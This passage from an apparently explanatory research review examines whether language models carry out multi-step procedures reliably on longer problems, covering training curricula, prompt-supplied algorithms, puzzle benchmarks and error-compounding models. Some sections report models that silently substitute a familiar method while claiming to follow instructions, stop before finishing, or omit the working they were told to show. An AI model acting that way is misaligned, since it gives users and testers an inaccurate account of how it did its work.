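The team also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, here generated by a program from fixed templates. Supervised fine-tuning gave good results on mixed operations at the training lengths, but its accuracy fell sharply on longer problems. Reinforcement learning generalized better to these. The difference may come partly from the templates, because the reinforcement-learning model didn't have to follow them and could work in its own way.

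Compound training also helped on trees and graphs shaped differently from those in training, but it helped only modestly when the task required a new skill, such as splitting points in two dimensions. The same asymmetry appeared in a small test with software tools, where practice on requests that needed one function call did not transfer well to requests that needed several.

These experiments used only 30 training updates, and the scores cover only final answers. Accuracy fell in early tests when the team asked for intermediate results, so the team stopped asking for them. Compound training improved answers on longer problems, but these scores can't establish whether the models execute every step faithfully.

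### When models do learn to compose

Several studies have found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on functions that transform strings. The model first learned the individual functions, then practised nesting them, so that the output of one became the input of the next. They found that the ability to compose carried over to a different task without reinforcement learning on that task's compositions, provided the model already knew the task's basic skills. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not have this effect.

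Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested combinations of facts instead of longer procedures. They invented biographies, trained a small model on some of the facts, and supplied others only in the prompt. Composite questions required both kinds of fact. One asked about the job of the business partner of a company's new chief editor.

After supervised training on the two skills separately, the model correctly answered 35% of composite questions that followed familiar chains of relations and 24% of those that involved relations missing from the training questions. After supervised training on composite questions instead, it scored 90% and 18%. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 composite questions then nearly doubled the accuracy of the model that had learned the skills separately. It did almost nothing for models with similar starting scores that had trained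 on a smaller set of composite questions, and models that lacked one of the two skills didn't generalize well either.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, built long problems by linking school mathematics questions so that each one uses the previous answer. In one example, the model has to solve three questions to get the final answer. The answer to the first is the \$10 a babysitter earns. The second sets the price of a wallet at ten times that number, and its answer is the \$5 more that Betty needs to buy it. The third uses 5 as the number of pages in each letter James writes to two friends twice a week, and its answer is the 1,040 pages he writes in a year.

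The team trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct with a curriculum, a planned sequence of increasing difficulty. It started with single questions and moved up to chains of five. The three alternatives in this table used the same amount of computation:

| Training | 1 question | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Single questions only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
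| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Lengths 1 to 5 in random order | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum from 1 to 5 | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 3.5% | 2.2% |

The order matters because a model learns little from problems it almost never solves. At the start, fewer than 4% of the model's attempts at five-question chains were correct. After training on chains of up to four questions, 9.2% were correct, so more attempts earned a reward. Motwani and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length when training uses only full-length chains, and that a curriculum of gradually longer chains avoids this exponential growth.

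The curriculum clearly improved performance within the training range. It helped only slightly beyond that range, where the model still failed more than 96% of chains of six. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a larger gain one step beyond training. After reinforcement learning on pairs of problems, a four-billion-parameter model scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%.

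A problem's structure matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to combine given numbers into an expression with a target value. The models generalized to problems with more numbers and to unfamiliar arrangements of the operations. They learned balanced arrangements earlier than deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some of the lopsided ones.

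### Why the studies seem to disagree

Differences in what the models practised explain much of the disagreement. Cheng's models and those in the *h1* curriculum received rewards on composed problems. When Cheng and colleagues trained only the separate skills, the model did poorly on composed problems, and training on single questions in *h1* barely improved performance on longer chains. Both results agree with He's. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same in mathematics, where reinforcement learning on separate skills gave strong results on each skill but rarely on problems that needed both.

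The short training runs in He's study are unlikely to be the explanation. In *h1*, training on single questions reached only 37% on pairs, compared with 59% for the whole curriculum, though both used the same amount of computation. Yuan's transfer result, however, shows that the practice in composing can come from another task.

Studies still disagree about whether a model has to see worked examples of composition before reinforcement learning starts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), which used chains of small algebra problems, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped substantially if the earlier supervised training had included chains of two. Without chains of two, reinforcement learning gave no improvement, even though the model had learned the individual skills. Yuan's and Cheng's models, however, learned to compose starting from the separate skills alone.

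A difference in starting accuracy could account for this. Cheng's model already answered 24% to 35% of composite questions correctly, so reinforcement learning had many successes to reward. Yuan's published training data start with single functions and pairs. A model that has never joined two problems may almost never solve a chain of three to five, which would leave little to reward. Starting the models in *Select and Improve* on pairs would test this explanation.

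### New maps and longer routes

A model can apply a procedure to entirely new material and still fail when the problem gets longer. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested these two kinds of generalization separately, using small transformers that find the shortest route between two points on a grid with some roads blocked. The models first trained on random walks through all the maps, which showed them which places were connected, and then learned shortest routes on only one map. Given a start and a destination, they had to write the moves directly, without writing out any working first.

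On new maps, the models found a shortest route more than 90% of the time when that route was no longer than those in training. For a fixed amount of training data, models did better with many different pairs of places than with many routes between the same pairs. When the training set was small, models scored 94% on new maps with one route per pair and 82% with 32 routes for each of fewer pairs.

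Accuracy fell sharply on longer routes, even on the map used for training. Unfamiliar positions in the text are an unlikely cause, because the random walks were much longer than the training routes. To find out more, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two halves that were both within the training range and asked the model for each half separately:

| | Routes of 21–30 moves | Routes of 31–40 moves |
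|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both halves correct when asked separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, given that both halves were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The halves became only slightly harder. If the last row had stayed at 81.1%, the model would have solved about 71% of the longer routes instead of 53%. Most of the decline therefore comes from routes where the model could solve both halves but not the whole. Tong and colleagues attribute this to instability when the model applies its rules many times. But splitting the route also gives the model a point on a shortest path, which it otherwise has to find itself. Some of the failures may therefore be failures to plan the route rather than failures to join two known pieces.

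Reinforcement learning made training more stable, but it never did better than the best supervised model and led to similar errors. Using the trained model better at test time, for instance by drawing more samples, improved scores but didn't fix the failure on long routes. Training on slightly longer examples did help.

This differs from He's result, where reinforcement learning extended further than supervised training. The models in He's study had extensive pretraining and wrote out their reasoning, while Tong's were small and answered directly. Either difference could affect the results, so neither study establishes which training method extends better in general.

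### Which methods need a correct check on harder problems?

Reinforcement learning needs a correct way to check answers to the problems it trains on, but the improvement can extend somewhat beyond those problems. He's models trained with checks on sequences of up to ten operations and improved on sequences of up to 30. In *Composition-RL*, training on combinations of two problems improved performance on combinations of three. In *h1*, the gains on chains of more than five questions were only a few percentage points, so further progress would probably have required training on chains of six or more questions with checked answers.

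Such checks take little effort when a program can build hard problems from easy ones, because it can also compute the answer from the parts. This is why Motwani and colleagues needed no new human labels. The same approach doesn't work for a problem that nobody knows how to break into parts.

Lee's basic loop needs no correct answers on harder problems, but it depends on the model already getting most slightly harder problems right, or at least on a filter that can pick out the right answers. Multiplication without written steps doesn't meet this condition. The developer also has to know which problems are slightly harder, which is easy to judge when problems differ in number of digits but not for most real work. The faster schedule, which took bigger steps, did use correct answers, because the team included a new length only when the model scored above 99% on it. The team acknowledges that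 a developer would normally have to estimate accuracy some other way.

A partial check can replace some of the missing answers. In the mazes, checking that every move was possible worked better than checking only that the path ended in the right place. For addition, a program can compare remainders after division by nine. For 19999 + 10001, the two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 2, so the sum must leave 3. The wrong answer 29000 leaves 2, so the program can reject it even if every model gives that answer.

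A developer can also check a small sample of answers at each new size to catch an error avalanche early. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of containing at least one error. Random problems may not reveal a shortcut, so the sample should also include deliberately difficult ones.

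## When the procedure is shown or written in the prompt, do models follow it on longer cases?

A user who can't retrain a model can still put the procedure in the prompt, as worked examples or written instructions, and hope the model follows it on longer cases.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Worked examples seem to extend best to longer cases when they leave little to guess. Zhou, Nova and colleagues showed this for addition in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022). An ordinary scratchpad for 478 + 356 might record only that 8 + 6 gives a 4 and a carry of 1. Their examples also gave the reason for each step, such as that the carry is 1 because 14 is more than 9. With examples of up to five digits in the prompt, OpenAI's Codex model could solve sums with answers of up to 19 digits, and it made about a ninth as many errors as with the best earlier prompting methods.

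*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested two leading models of the time on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. Worked examples in the prompt clearly helped only when they came from the same narrow class of problems as the question. Even then, the benefit soon faded as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples.

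The difference is probably due to how much the examples specify. A few columns of addition, with the carry rule spelled out, can show every kind of step in a longer sum. With a taller stack of blocks, the model has to keep track of more blocks and work out how the pattern continues. The two studies used different models as well as different tasks, so they can't confirm this explanation, but it fits the coin-flip result of Anil and colleagues, where one simple step also covers every case.

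### Written instructions of up to 95 steps

The benchmark by Panda and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its checks on single steps, removes the guesswork by listing every step of the longer case in the instructions. Each problem gives two input numbers and then between 5 and 95 steps, such as $S_6 = S_5 \times S_3$. The look-back depth controls how far back a step can reach for its numbers. At depth 1, a step can use only the latest result and the second input, while at depth 7 it can also use the six results before the latest one. The team varied the depth, the operations and the inputs to build 55,000 problems, which they gave to 15 openly available models.

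Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures. The ten models that usually showed their working completed an average of 89% of a 5-step procedure before going wrong, but only 28% of a 95-step one.

The drop from 89% to 28% means that the models got through four or five steps of the short procedures and about 27 steps of the long ones. Even a model with the same small chance of an error at every step would complete a smaller share of a longer procedure, so these percentages don't show that the models became less reliable at each step.

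The types of error are better evidence of a change with length. Wrong numbers, swapped numbers and skipped steps together made up 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures and 36.3% in the longest. The models also picked the wrong number more often when steps could reach further back. On problems that mixed operations, such errors were about 15% of first errors at depth 1 and 22–26% at greater depths.

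Many responses contained no readable answer. As the procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, these responses became about 25 percentage points more common, and their share of all incorrect responses rose from 29% to 43%. When a model reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without answering, the team reran the problem with the longest text the model supports, so a tight limit can't explain most of these failures. Some models wrote fewer steps than the procedure contained. Others copied the instructions line by line but calculated only some of the values. Among the responses that appeared to have the right number of steps, only 37% had every step correct.

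### Results for the strongest models

Accuracy varied widely among the 15 models. Two got at most 2% of all answers right, and the best got 60%. The next table compares the three strongest models with two smaller ones on the whole benchmark and on an easier part of it. The easier problems also have 5 to 95 steps, but they use inputs between 0 and 1, a look-back depth of 1, and either addition alone or mixed operations.

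| Model | Answers correct, whole benchmark | Answers correct, easier problems | Every step correct, easier problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.0% | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 96.8% | 99.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 56.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 49.0% | 79.8% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 19.7% | 36.0% | 31.2% |

The last two columns include only stored responses with visible working. gpt-oss-120b had just 272 of these and Kimi-K2.5 had 773, so their figures may not be typical. DeepSeek-V3.2's figures cover all 2,000 easier problems, which average 50 steps. They show that a model from 2025 could follow written instructions for dozens of steps almost without error.

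The same model got only 57% of answers right on the whole benchmark, partly because the arithmetic can be extremely hard. Some multiplication procedures end in numbers close to $10^{190}$, and the scoring requires a match to three decimal places. Across all the models, accuracy was 35 percentage points lower on multiplication and division than on addition and subtraction. Rounding probably lowered the scores too. In 16% of DeepSeek-V3.2's stored responses with every step correct, the final answer was still marked wrong. The check on single steps allowed for rounding carried over from earlier steps, but the check on final answers did not.

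Large numbers don't explain the whole decline. Panda and colleagues found that, for the 13 models with complete records, accuracy on problems in which every value stayed below 100 still fell from 60% for procedures of 5 or 15 steps to 34% for those of 85 or 95 steps. Across the whole benchmark, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi-K2.5 each lost more than 55 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures. The team didn't test any commercial frontier models.

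### Puzzles with the algorithm supplied

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple ran a much more widely discussed test in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles of adjustable size.

One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A short procedure solves the puzzle for any number of disks $n$:

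1. Move the top $n - 1$ disks to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the other $n - 1$ disks onto it.

Steps 1 and 3 are the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the same procedure solves them. With pegs A, B and C and three disks numbered from the smallest, the solution is 1 to C, 2 to B, 1 to B, 3 to C, 1 to A, 2 to C, 1 to C. Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, from 7 for three disks to 31 for five, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

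| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Near-zero accuracy from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks to another peg | $2^n - 1$ moves | 8–9 disks (255–511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their agents across a river | 11 moves for three pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
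| Blocks World | Merge two stacks into one in a new order | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks | 30 blocks |

The models included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The team collected 25 responses per model for each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. In each puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero as the size increased, but the number of moves required didn't determine when this happened. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed the three-pair River Crossing puzzle, which takes fewer moves, often as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

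As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer chains of thought until about the size where accuracy collapsed. Beyond that size, they unexpectedly wrote less, although most were far below their token limits. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude.

Shojaee and colleagues then added an algorithm to the prompt for two of the puzzles. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before, even though following a known method should take less work than finding one. They conclude that reasoning models have difficulty both discovering a solution and executing logical steps.

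This conclusion is plausible for the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle is famous, so the models had probably learned the procedure in training, and repeating it in the prompt would add little. If so, the difficulty must lie in something other than discovering the method.

The team added the Checker Jumping test to answer the objection that models already knew the Hanoi algorithm, but this test is weaker evidence. Its algorithm is a search that tries possible moves and backs up after a dead end. It doesn't give the next correct move, so a model that follows it may still have to explore many wrong paths. Both prompts also stated only that the model "can use" the algorithm, so ignoring it didn't violate an instruction.

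### Objections and replies

The best-known response to the Apple paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), was partly a joke. It credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen said in a later post that it was intended to be "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*), and The Decoder reports that Lawsen called it a joke filled with errors. Some of its objections are still sound, and Shojaee and colleagues answered several of them in a revised version of their paper. A team in Spain also repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each setting (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*).

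One objection is that the answers were too long to fit within the token limit. An early version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks, on the mistaken assumption that models rewrite the full list of moves at every step. In the corrected version, Lawsen estimates about ten tokens per move. At that rate, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not 13, and eight disks need only about 2,550. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper. They also point out that the first wrong move usually comes early, at around move 100 of 1,023 for ten disks. Token limits therefore can't explain the collapse at eight or nine disks.

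The objection about River Crossing is much stronger. The original test included puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They argue that their conclusion still holds because the models mostly failed from three pairs on.

That reply may be right about the models they tested, but it doesn't hold for reasoning models in general. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles that used a two-person boat, the same size as in Apple's three-pair puzzle. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The solution takes 197 crossings but repeats a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back, so nobody leaves their partner. The model did worst on the puzzle with five pairs and a three-person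 boat, which has a shorter solution but no such simple pattern.

Another objection is that the models could have continued but chose not to write out such long lists. Lawsen cites a response in which a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". The Decoder reports that Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, made a similar point about the shorter chains of thought, arguing that a model shows good judgment when it looks for an alternative to thousands of error-prone steps.

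Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether models fail large Tower of Hanoi puzzles because they avoid writing long answers. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, and it wrote less per request on the largest puzzles even though no request called for a long list. Avoiding long answers therefore can't be the whole explanation. Accumulated errors could still explain the failures, because the model had to get every stage right to finish the puzzle.

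Random sampling could also cause errors. A program normally picks each token partly at random, so a long list gives it many chances to pick a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek-R1 always produce its most probable token. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi then collapsed at eight disks, where the model had solved 18% of puzzles with random sampling. In Blocks World, the model failed at four blocks, where it had solved 44% with random sampling. Random sampling therefore didn't cause the collapse. Ordinary slips still could have, because a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

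Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got past move 100 with 10. This counts against a constant error rate per move. The shortest 12-disk solution begins with the same 1,023 moves as the whole 10-disk solution, so those moves are no harder. The model may have used a different method for the larger puzzle, as Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to do for sums of different lengths in Raju and Netrapalli's study.

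Models that can't list the moves can often write a program that does. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program to solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard solutions probably appear in the training data, and that they wanted to test reasoning without tools. They compare this restriction to a mathematics exam where students must integrate by hand.

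Both points are reasonable because they concern different abilities. A correct program is evidence that a model can state the procedure, even if it memorized the program. Writing the program doesn't require the model to carry out any moves, so it doesn't show whether the model can execute the procedure. But if a model can write a correct program, its failure to list 32,767 moves is a poor reason to conclude that it doesn't know how to solve the puzzle.

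### Newer models and longer reasoning

The puzzle results come from models that are no longer the strongest available, so they don't establish the limits of current models. *LongCoT*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests newer models on longer problems. Its 2,500 problems cover chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short question and a checkable answer, but solving it takes many connected steps and tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Leading models can do each step individually.

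In the scores released with the benchmark, GPT-5.2 got 9.8% of the problems right and Gemini 3 Pro got 6.1%. These scores reflect planning as well as execution, because the models have to work out the sequence of steps themselves, whereas the instructions of Panda and colleagues give the full sequence. A model might fail because it chose the wrong sequence, not because it made a mistake in a step.

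OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, which did well on a different test of long reasoning. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) gave models questions with two possible answers that require increasingly deep chains of deduction. Random guessing scores 50%. In results from October 2026, GPT-5.5 remained highly accurate up to a depth of 16 and declined at depths of 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 did nearly as well up to 12, then declined sharply between 14 and 16 and scored close to random guessing at 22. Most other models declined sharply after 10.

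These depths can't be compared directly with the number of steps in other tasks. In the informal check described earlier, GPT-5.5 also correctly multiplied pairs of nine-digit numbers, which takes 81 single-digit products and many additions by the school method. A model can therefore be reliable over a long calculation and still fail on a deduction that appears to have fewer steps.

### Four kinds of failure

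When a model doesn't complete a procedure correctly, at least four different things may have happened:

| Outcome | What the model does | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot execute | Gets the step itself wrong, even in a short case | Ask for single steps from a given state |
| Slips | Gets most steps right but makes an occasional error | Check every step at several lengths |
| Declines | Stops early or only describes the remaining steps | Ask for the rest in smaller parts |
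| Silently substitutes | Uses another method without saying so | Change the procedure so that the usual method gives a different answer |

The cause of a low score is easy to misread. Olmo-3-7B-Think got only 2% of final answers right in tests by Panda and colleagues, but at least some of its failures seem to come from copying an example in the prompt rather than from bad arithmetic. In one failure that they reproduce, the model answered 42, the number the prompt used to illustrate the answer format. In another response to the same problem, it carried out every step correctly.

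A missing answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have either declined to continue or got stuck. In another experiment by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns at the Tower of Hanoi and began to struggle with as few as four disks. In most trials they made only legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. They hadn't declined to continue, and they could apply the rules for a single move, but they weren't following the procedure that solves the puzzle.

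Silent substitution is the hardest outcome to notice because it can produce correct answers. In the five-step example from Panda and colleagues shown earlier, the inputs are 8 and 7 and the answer is 8. Most of the operations cancel out:

$$S_7 = S_2 + S_5 = S_2 + (S_4 - S_2) = S_4 = S_3 - S_2 = S_1.$$

The prompt told models to carry out every step and not to optimize. But the answer is always the first input, so a model can get it right by simplifying the expression or copying a number. On this problem, gpt-oss-120b gave only the answer, 8, so we can't tell from its response whether it followed the instructions.

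The models may have left out steps partly because the prompt required all the working but also required the output to contain only the answer. Still, gpt-oss-120b had the highest overall accuracy of the 15 models and rarely showed its working, so the model ranked first by final answers was also one of the models whose execution was hardest to check.

A tester can check whether a model is using a familiar method instead of the one in the prompt by changing the procedure. For example, a prompt could ask for column addition with every carry ignored, so that 478 + 356 gives 724 instead of 834. A model that answers 834 has used ordinary addition, even if it says that it followed the instructions. An answer of 724 is evidence that the model used the altered rule on that sum. It could still revert to ordinary addition on a longer sum, so the tester has to repeat the check at each length of interest.

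## Why does accuracy fall as steps accumulate, and what restores it?

A model that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks, because a single slip is enough to spoil the result. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, regardless of what came before, and never repairs an error. Its chance of completing $n$ steps without an error is $p^n$. Setting this equal to a success rate $s$ and solving for the number of steps gives the horizon length:

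$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Step accuracy | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer. A test of 100 single steps could hardly detect the difference between the last two rows, since both models would usually get a perfect score. Progress that looks slow on short tests can therefore hide rapid growth in the length of task a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* takes its title from this effect. But a model that gets through 693 steps half the time is 99% reliable for only ten, as the last column shows.

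The formula depends on three assumptions. One is that accuracy is the same at every step, which is false if some steps are harder than others or if the model gets worse as its text grows. Another is that the model never repairs an error, so the formula underestimates how often final answers are correct when a model does fix its mistakes.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which isn't true if they cluster in some runs. Suppose nine runs in ten contain no errors, while in the tenth the model gets every tenth step wrong. Average step accuracy is 99%, so the formula predicts that half the runs will have failed by step 69, but 90% of them succeed, however long they are.

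*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) shows compounding in more realistic work, where models do computing tasks at a command line. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, the gap widened to 47% against 16%. These figures match $0.88^6$ and $0.74^6$ because the averages are geometric means, which reproduce the overall result even if some segments are much harder than others. The match is therefore not evidence of a constant error rate.

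### Accuracy that falls during a run

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested whether step accuracy stays constant by having models keep a running total. Each model received a list of 100 common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model was given a word and had to add its number to the total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57. The prompt supplies the knowledge and the plan, so the task tests only execution.

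The first experiments used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to give the total without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. The models' step accuracy started close to 100% and fell as they went on. If it had stayed constant, it would have had to be about 95.5% or lower to produce this result.

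The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs, so the individual operations weren't the problem. Accuracy slowly declined when the models had to keep a running total of numbers given directly in the prompt, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

The decline had two likely causes, the growing length of the text and the accumulation of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones and made a chosen share of those wrong. They then measured step accuracy at turn 100, so a planted error didn't automatically make the next step wrong.

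Both explanations were partly right. With an error-free history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but this loss shrank as models got larger and almost disappeared above 200 billion parameters. Errors planted in the history lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a history full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

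Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where they reason at length before each reply, did not show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for a correct answer more than a likely continuation. The experiment also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have treated each turn as a new problem. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step, however, did not prevent the effect.

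Evidence from realistic tasks is less exact, because whether a given step was a mistake is often a matter of opinion. The researchers read annotated failures of AI agents, which are models that act through tools, and judged that some resembled self-conditioning: 20% of failures on general-assistant questions, 33% in online shopping, and 48% in simulated household chores.

### When later steps are harder

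Accuracy can also fall during a run because the task gets harder. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B 400 records to process with thinking mode off. For each record, the model had to write a running count, a code and a sum, or report that the code was a duplicate. Errors in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. But some duplicates in the second half repeated a code from 150 or 300 records earlier, which could not happen near the start. When the earlier copy was only 5 or 40 records back, the model missed no more duplicates late in the run than early on. It also began to report new codes as duplicates, perhaps because it had seen so many codes by then.

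The count stayed correct for all 8,000 steps in 20 runs. Serval then introduced a single error by raising one count by 10. In every run, the model continued from the wrong number, adding one each time. Each later step was correct given the previous count, so the error carried forward here without causing new ones. The result may have differed from the running-sum test because adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total.

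Inherited errors are common in longer work too. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of extended data analysis, reports that long-run problems, such as using the wrong intermediate result, accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's failed turns and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. The most common of these problems was a turn that was correct in itself but built on an earlier wrong result. Counting failed turns therefore overstates the number of separate mistakes.

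### How far can stronger models go?

The running-sum researchers also gave models the whole list of words in a single prompt and asked only for the final total. They looked for the longest list that each model got right at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

All of these models reasoned before answering. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond about six steps.

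If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 9,750 steps, and Claude's to one in 1,900. These rates are rough because a model can add numbers in groups instead of one at a time. The researchers therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to shorten. The pattern was similar. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, and all did much better with it.

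These models date from 2025, and later work has tested more demanding procedures. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns any text into a 128-bit code. Tools did the arithmetic exactly, but the model had to call them in order, 196 times in all, and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right. Another 71 runs produced no code because the model went in circles, it stopped early, or the researchers aborted the run during development.

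If errors were independent, a step accuracy of 99.75% would also give 21 correct runs out of 34, but some of the errors were clearly not random. The procedure has 64 rounds, and in seven long runs the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, which it never did in a successful run. Skipping the same rounds repeatedly suggests a fault in how the model follows the procedure, which the compounding formula can't represent.

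Adding steps can also reduce accuracy more than adding data. In He and colleagues' list-editing experiments, accuracy fell much faster with size when the model had to make a series of insertions than when it had to make only one.

### Errors that build up to a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli propose a different explanation for why long calculations fail. Each step of an addition depends on only a few tokens, but attention also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. They assume that the resulting errors add up as the text gets longer. The model writes the right digit if the total error stays below a threshold. Writing a definite digit then removes that small error, much as rounding does in Wei's multiplication grid.

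They compare the real model with an imaginary one that makes no errors. The difference between the two models' internal outputs has $q$ components, which they treat as random numbers whose typical size grows in proportion to the length $c$ of the problem. The answer is correct if the sum of their squares stays below the threshold. For a whole number $q$, this gives an accuracy of

$$a = \Pr\!\left(Z_1^2 + \dots + Z_q^2 < \frac{q}{r c^2}\right),$$

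where each $Z$ is a standard normal random variable. The parameter $r$ is a noise rate: the higher it is, the shorter the problems on which the model starts to fail. Roughly speaking, $q$ is the number of wrong tokens that compete seriously with the right one, and a larger $q$ makes the fall in accuracy steeper. Both depend on the model and the prompt, but not on the length.

For $q = 2$ the formula simplifies to $1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. The next table compares it with independent slips, with both set to 50% accuracy at length 100:

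| Length | Independent slips | Threshold model, $q = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 99.998% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

If errors are independent, a tester would already see many failures at length 25. In the threshold model, accuracy is almost perfect at that length and then drops quickly, so many correct answers at short lengths give the tester little warning of the drop.

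Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The eight tasks were list reversal, a chain of multiplications and additions, a selection problem, the Tower of Hanoi, binary addition, multiplication, and ordinary addition with and without a prescribed algorithm. The formula fitted well in almost every case, while a constant error rate per token did not. The Hanoi prompt gave a rule for finding each move and asked for only the first $c$ moves of a ten-disk puzzle. On the fitted curves, accuracy falls to 50% at about 130 moves for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37 for DeepSeek-R1. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence that accumulated noise, not a failure of reasoning, explains the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues reported.

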